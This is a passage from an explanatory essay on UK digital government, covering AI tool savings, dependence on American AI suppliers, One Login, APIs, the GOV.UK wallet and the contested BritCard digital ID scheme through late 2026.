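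The savings from the tools themselves are far below £45 billion. HMRC's Copilot pilot projected a saving of two million working hours a year, which comes to £100 million if each hour is worth a generous £50. Consult's 200,000 hours would add £10 million in total. Together these are about 0.25% of £45 billion.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because HMRC is one organisation and Consult does one task. So suppose that HMRC needs all 50,000 licences to save its two million hours, or 40 hours a year for each person. If all of the roughly six million public sector workers saved as much, the total would be worth about £12 billion. But many of them are nurses, teachers and police officers, who spend much less of their day on documents than tax officials do. Office assistants alone can't plausibly deliver the £45 billion. The rest would have to come from changing how services work, which is slower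 and requires better data and newer systems.

Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. An official who finishes a briefing 20 minutes early may use the time to improve it, answer more emails or go home. The Treasury saves money only if the department employs fewer people, or does more work it would otherwise have paid for. David Black, interviewed in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, complained that "we're lacking good evidence that the productivity benefits justify the cost" and pointed to a price rise of about 6% for government customers. He thinks free tools do largely the same job.

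The government defends Copilot partly on security grounds, because it keeps sensitive material inside systems that departments control, which a public chatbot doesn't. That is a good reason to pay something for it, though it doesn't establish how much. Kyle told Parliament that the Copilot experiment showed the government's commitment to better value for the taxpayer. The AI Taskforce, which leads AI adoption across the public sector, is now responsible for turning such experiments into savings. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as the taskforce's chair, with a direct line to the prime minister.

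### American models and missing records

Critics have objected that the British state is coming to depend on American AI companies. Redbox ran on Anthropic's Claude model, according to NHS England. But in its public record of the tool, DSIT answered "No" when asked whether an external supplier was involved, presumably because i.AI's own staff wrote the software around the model. Readers of that record could easily miss that an American company supplied the model that wrote the answers.

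The move to Copilot has made the government more dependent on outside suppliers. It owned the Redbox software and could in principle have replaced one model with another, but it rents the whole of Copilot from Microsoft. DSIT was due to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when the government should build its own technology and when it should buy, but Murray paused it in his letter. He said that staff were renegotiating large technology contracts instead of writing more guidance. This may well save money sooner, but it also meant that ministers closed several home-made tools before publishing a rule for deciding which ones to keep.

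Ministers replied more directly in December 2026, when they announced a £2 million contract with Doubleword, a British company founded by university researchers, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The 18-month contract will give the government access to leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hosted on computers in the UK. Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. A foreign company could not cut off a model that the government already runs on British machines, but the government would still need new models, and the contract doesn't require them to be developed in Britain. The sum is also small for a government that is buying tens of thousands of Copilot licences.

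Another complaint is that there are no records of some prompts, the questions and instructions that officials type into AI systems. If a model helped to write a minister's briefing, the prompt may be the only evidence of what the official asked for and left out. Black said that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones, in which case the department has no copy.

The government's main transparency measure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a description of each tool they use. Murray told MPs that its compulsory introduction was continuing. The descriptions show that a tool exists, who is responsible for it and what it is for, but an entry for a general chatbot can't show what thousands of officials asked it. This gap matters much less for Consult or Extract, because the original responses and maps survive and anyone with access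 to them can check the result.

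## O'Malley's case for joining up government systems

Peter Kyle launched the government's digital blueprint eight days after Clifford's plan came out. Most headlines were about driving licences, which people would soon be able to carry on their phones. O'Malley (2025) argued in *Introducing The 'Push Notification' State*, an article for PoliticsHome, that the blueprint itself mattered far more. He admitted that it looked like a dull strategy document, but thought it "almost startlingly ambitious" because it promised to connect databases that departments had always kept separate.

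### Three generations

O'Malley dates the first generation of digital government to the 1990s, when departments put services such as tax returns online. The second began in 2011 with GDS, which redesigned those services and brought them together on one website, GOV.UK. He thinks a third is now starting, in which the systems behind the website will share data. At present they mostly don't. Someone who moves house can tell HMRC online, but HMRC won't pass the new address to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, or the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA).

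In a 2024 post, O'Malley called the government's approach to digital services the best thing the Conservatives had done in office. When GDS began, the government didn't know how many websites it had. GDS organised GOV.UK around tasks, so that people checking a benefit payment didn't need to know which department paid it. It also built tools for every department to use, such as Notify, which sends texts, emails and letters. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2020) says that GDS later called this approach "government as a platform", and that cutting public spending was also a big part of the agenda.

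O'Malley called GDS's veto over digital spending an "enormous power-grab" by the Cabinet Office, and thought it worked because a powerful minister, Francis Maude, supported it. Many departments resented losing their websites, and HMRC, DWP and the Home Office were all critics of GDS, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. But the American government modelled its US Digital Service on GDS, and in 2016 Britain came top of a United Nations ranking of online government. By 2020 it had fallen to seventh (Public Digital, 2020). The fall is consistent with O'Malley's complaint that later ministers let GDS's powers weaken, though Britain could also have fallen because other countries improved.

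O'Malley disclosed that someone close to him had worked at GDS, and he presented its critics' views fairly. Chris Cook of the Financial Times objected that GOV.UK made life harder for specialists and made it less clear which department was responsible for what. Tom Forth wanted digital powers to go to departments and councils. O'Malley's friend Howard, in *The best thing the Tories did in office is a joke*, agreed that renewing a passport was "miraculously easy" but thought departments too rarely followed GDS's style guide.

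### How the parts fit together

O'Malley's case starts with One Login, which he called the "glue" between services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025) counted more than 44 accounts for dealing with government. Replacing them with a single account saves people from remembering passwords, but O'Malley cared more about matching records. If one account opens both a tax record and a benefits record, the government can be confident that the two belong to the same person.

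The second part is APIs, which let the computers that hold the matched records exchange data. DSIT said it would make public bodies publish a standard set of APIs, starting with every new service in central government. O'Malley compared this to the "Bezos mandate", an order Amazon's founder gave his divisions in 2002. HMRC already has an API that lets businesses send VAT returns straight from their accounting software, and more than 500 software providers connect to it.

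Under the "once only" rule, if a person has given information to one service, others can reuse it, "with appropriate safeguards". For example, a person would give HMRC a new address once, and HMRC would pass it to DWP and the DVLA.

The last part is the GOV.UK app, which contains a digital wallet. The wallet holds credentials, which are digital proofs of facts about someone, such as having passed a driving test. O'Malley's *The "BritCard" digital ID proposal is a good idea* gives the example of a doctor who issues a credential for sickness benefit. DWP would learn that the patient was entitled to the money but not what was wrong with them. DSIT wanted every service that issues a card or paper proof to offer a digital version by the end of 2027.

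Some of this has worked before on a smaller scale. When the Home Office registered EU citizens after Brexit, it worked with HMRC and DWP to automate residency checks for over six million people. The Tell Us Once service passes news of a death to several departments. Both are good evidence that departments can share data for one well-defined purpose, but weaker evidence that they can do it routinely. In *Introducing GOV.UK accounts* (2020), the Government Digital Service had already said it wanted to link services, offer help proactively and stop asking people for the same information repeatedly.

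### Free school meals, before and after

If the Department for Education wanted a system to check whether a family qualifies for free school meals, it would need information held by HMRC and DWP. O'Malley wrote that the department would currently have to hold meetings and set up a special technical process to get it. Agreements to share data can take months or even years to negotiate, according to the blueprint, and parents whose child qualifies may then need to apply for up to 15 services.

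O'Malley's alternative is for the department to "write a few lines of code" that request the information through an API. Combined with the rest of the blueprint, the process might go like this:

1. A parent signs in with One Login, which has already checked who they are.
2. The education department's software asks HMRC's and DWP's systems for the relevant facts about income and benefits.
3. The software applies the rules and confirms that the child qualifies.
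4. Other services reuse that result, so the parent doesn't have to prove the same thing again.
5. The parent's wallet receives a credential, which they can show to anyone else who needs proof.

The example is persuasive, but the few lines of code replace only the technical arrangements. Officials would still have to agree which data the education department may see and what it may do with it, and reaching that agreement can take years. One Login also links an adult's own accounts but doesn't link parents to their children. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported a single identifier for every child, which would help fill that gap. If DWP's record is wrong, the mistake reaches every service that reuses it. The blueprint acknowledges that "automated mistakes can scale quickly".

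### Old systems and awkward institutions

Liz Lutgendorff, O'Malley's partner, spent eleven years at GDS and wrote in his newsletter about why government technology is so hard to fix. In *Why the new GOV.UK app is a big deal*, O'Malley quotes her as having found that ideas which look "elegant and simple on paper" often fail when they meet real people and institutions. She said institutions create "antipatterns", common ways of working that cause more trouble than they solve, which digital services have to overcome. She was still proud of what the UK had achieved.

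A reader replied with the example of a payroll system that three arms of government were to share. Each insisted on keeping its own expense categories, so the system ended up with separate entries for "Parking (multi storey)" and "Car Parking (multi storey)". Settling that kind of disagreement requires somebody to persuade two of the three to give up their lists, which an API can't do.

O'Malley once had to change his address with the DVLA on paper at a Post Office because its website rejected the apostrophe in his name. He wrote that some modern-looking forms on GOV.UK just send an email to a civil servant, who types the details into an ancient system. An API has little to connect to there. When DSIT wrote the blueprint, only half of public services were digital at all, and the number of the riskiest old systems had risen by 26% in a year.

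If O'Malley is right that GDS succeeded because it could overrule departments, he should worry that the new GDS would have less power to do so and a harder job than in 2011. In the blueprint, DSIT promised departments that the new GDS was "not here to take the wheel" and would rely less on controls. GDS did plan to make APIs compulsory and to hold cabinet ministers responsible for their departments' results, but a minister who reports poor results on data sharing faces a much milder penalty than one who can't sign an IT contract.

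DSIT had promised a detailed roadmap by summer 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) appeared the following January, with plans up to 2030. The Institute for Government welcomed more flexible funding but judged that the roadmap failed to address "key cultural, skills and organisational barriers", which is close to Lutgendorff's point.

O'Malley did not mention AI in his PoliticsHome article, but it depends on the same repairs. DSIT wrote that the public sector had a long way to go in using AI, partly because of "the data fundamentals needed to make AI possible". It also planned to test GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers businesses' questions about government rules and services.

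### The "push notification" state

Once the systems are connected, the government can contact people first. O'Malley took this idea from *Platformland*, a book by Richard Pope, who contributed to the blueprint. Pope imagines an app a little like Facebook, with notifications that remind people to file a tax return, enrol a child in school or apply for a benefit they are eligible for. The Government Digital Service's *Visualising modern digital government* (2025) illustrates something similar, including a phone screen with a message that its owner may be eligible for an insulation grant.

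This would be an improvement for people who miss out on help because they have never heard of it. But O'Malley raised several problems himself. Linking systems creates "tricky questions of privacy". A government that sends reminders instead of waiting for people to call might feel paternalistic. It could also upset the balance of power in Westminster, where each department is an "independent fiefdom". If one department can look inside another's systems, it becomes less clear who is in charge of what. He didn't offer a solution to any of these problems in the article. The last is probably the most neglected, since departments have resisted GDS over smaller losses of control.

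In his first long post on the blueprint, O'Malley compared it with DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency that Elon Musk led in the United States. He thought the British plans could remake the state "almost as dramatically". But he preferred Britain's gradual approach to Musk's "bull in a china shop" one, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Login Required*.

The two projects are more closely related than that contrast suggests. Barack Obama's officials had modelled the US Digital Service on GDS. Donald Trump created DOGE by turning that agency into the US DOGE Service, as the Tony Blair Institute's *How the US DOGE Service Can Help Reimagine US Government* explains. He did so on 20 January 2025, the day before Kyle launched the blueprint. *Big Automated Government in a Time of Austerity*, an essay from March 2025, uses DOGE as a warning about the financial costs and democratic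 harms of too much faith in technology. It calls extremely joined-up government "a nice idea on paper" and recommends tidying up gradually while getting things done. O'Malley could accept much of that advice, but even if engineers build the systems carefully, they can't choose who runs them after an election.

### BritCard, and the Farage question

That problem became harder to avoid in mid-2025, when O'Malley backed digital identity cards. Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, had published a proposal by Kirsty Innes, Morgan Wild and Laurel Boxall for a "BritCard", which would be mandatory, according to the Institute for Government.

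Employers must check that new staff have the right to work in Britain, and landlords must check that tenants have the right to rent. A British citizen can show a passport, but not everyone has one, and some immigrants have to gather a pile of paperwork. With BritCard, an employer would scan a QR code on the new employee's phone. O'Malley liked the plan partly because One Login could verify people and the GOV.UK wallet could hold the card, so the government had already built most of what it needed.

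O'Malley had long been sceptical of identity cards. He called himself "temperamentally pretty liberal" but said he had been "radicalised as a state-capacity guy". He reasoned that no government could abolish the checks without being accused of going soft on illegal migration, so it might as well make them less painful. He also thought a digital proof of status could protect people from the state. In the Windrush scandal, the government wrongly deported dozens of long-term legal residents because they lacked paperwork.

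Peter Wells, O'Malley's ally in the postcode campaign, doubted that BritCard could ever have an authoritative, up-to-date record of everyone with the right to be in the country. This weakens the Windrush argument in particular, because a digital card protects legal residents only if the official record behind it is correct. Anyone missing from the record would fail the check more quickly than before. Pope saw sensible ideas in the proposal but was nervous about reducing many kinds of credential to a single "card".

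Other critics worried more about who might use BritCard. Ian Dunt, a commentator and friend of O'Malley's, thought a government could easily use it to persecute minorities. The Labour MP Clive Lewis called it a "gift-wrapped surveillance state for Farage". O'Malley relied on two replies from Innes. The first was that an oppressive government could build its own system anyway, so it is better to build one now with legal limits and give people control over their data. The second was that voters are less likely to turn to authoritarians if the government works well.

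The first reply is weaker than O'Malley allows. GDS started an earlier identity system, Verify, in 2012 and spent over £250 million on it before giving up. If building an identity system is that slow and expensive, a hostile government that inherits a working one saves years. A new parliamentary majority could also repeal the legal limits. The second reply is a reasonable hope, but it depends on digital services improving a great deal, and visibly, before an election.

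Within weeks, O'Malley published his essay on the danger of Farage breaking the British state. He put the chance of Farage taking power in 2029 at "not massive, but well above zero" and wanted people to act early to prevent the worst outcomes, but his detailed argument is behind a paywall. His support for BritCard would be easier to defend if he explained which safeguards could survive a Farage government.

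### Security and the single database

Some critics doubt that One Login is safe even under a well-meaning government. GDS received a warning in November 2022 that the system had "serious data protection failings" and that GDS should suspend the live service, according to Computer Weekly's *Why the Gov.uk App could (maybe, possibly...) be a turning point*. In March 2025 a penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in, found that attackers could compromise the system. GDS refused to publish its full assessment of the data protection risks, saying this would create security problems, but promised a "digestible version".

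That is a legitimate reason to withhold technical details, but it leaves outsiders to take GDS's word for the rest. The Government Digital Service's *Our approach to keeping GOV.UK One Login secure* (2026) points to a new Government Cyber Action Plan for better defences. GDS has since begun to offer passkeys, Jadhav reports in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026). A passkey is a secret that stays on the user's device, so a fake website can't trick anyone into typing it in. Passkeys make it much harder to steal one person's account, but don't prevent an attack on the system behind it.

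The privacy campaigners medConfidential object to the design itself. In *Rest of Government*, a response to a GDS consultation, the group said officials intended to stop people from having more than one identity in the system. An accountant who is also a magistrate, and uses her maiden name for some purposes, may have good reasons to keep her roles separate. The group feared that the proposed regulation would let GDS share the whole database almost anywhere in government. It also pointed out that people need a working email address and a phone number to get an account.

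This directly challenges O'Malley's argument, because he values One Login for the feature medConfidential dislikes. If people could keep several unconnected identities, the government couldn't be sure that two records belonged to the same person, and much of the "once only" rule would stop working.

Ministers have answered part of the objection. A witness responsible for digital government told a UK Parliament committee that an identity check could return only yes or no, whereas showing a driving licence also reveals a person's age and address. DSIT promised in the blueprint that people would be able to see and control how services use their data. The yes-or-no answer limits what an employer or a shop learns, but not what departments learn from each other. O'Malley mentions a better protection against that, Estonia's X-Road system, which lets citizens read a log of every time an official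 body has looked at their data.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

One Login has grown quickly. In January 2025 it covered just over 50 services, and about six million people had used it to prove their identity. By September 2026 it had more than 23 million users, according to Jadhav. HMRC, one of the big services O'Malley was waiting for, has worked with the Government Digital Service (GDS) to bring it to millions of people, according to GDS's *Testing a different way to improve complex public services*. In October the government also began letting users prove their identity with information their bank has already verified, under a £4.7 million contract described in McConvey's *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification* (2026). This is progress on logging in, but it doesn't show how often departments reuse each other's data, which is what O'Malley was most excited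 about.

The app came out in the summer of 2025. GDS had refused to build one in 2013, and Computer Weekly called the first version "incredibly basic". O'Malley agreed that it was little more than an index of links to GOV.UK, but thought it mattered because the government could now reach people directly on their phones.

The wallet is at a more contentious stage. Guidance in September 2026 indicated that only the government's own wallet would hold original credentials and that certified private companies would get versions derived from them (Burt, 2026, *UK guidance indicates only gov't digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*). MPs were still debating the design that month (Burt, 2026, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*).

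Burnham's team announced in July 2026 that he would scrap the national digital ID and spend the money on the cost of living. Starmer had adopted the idea in September 2025, mainly to curb illegal migration. Dutton (2025) had argued that month in *A Digital ID Card?* that it wouldn't stop illegal migration and would probably lead to more privacy violations and more stolen data. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. The government was still working on it in June 2026, when it recruited business and charity leaders to help (Cabinet Office, *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID*, 2026).

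Starmer's digital ID scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). That is a lot for something O'Malley thought the government had mostly built, although the scheme wasn't necessarily the one Labour Together had designed. The title of Burt's *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations* (2026) indicates that the public spending watchdog has since taken a view closer to O'Malley's.

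New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that Burnham kept the right-to-work checks, which remain mandatory for all employers. So the nuisance that changed O'Malley's mind is still there. The wallet could one day hold a credential proving someone's right to work, but ministers would have to persuade the public that this wasn't the identity card the government had just abandoned.
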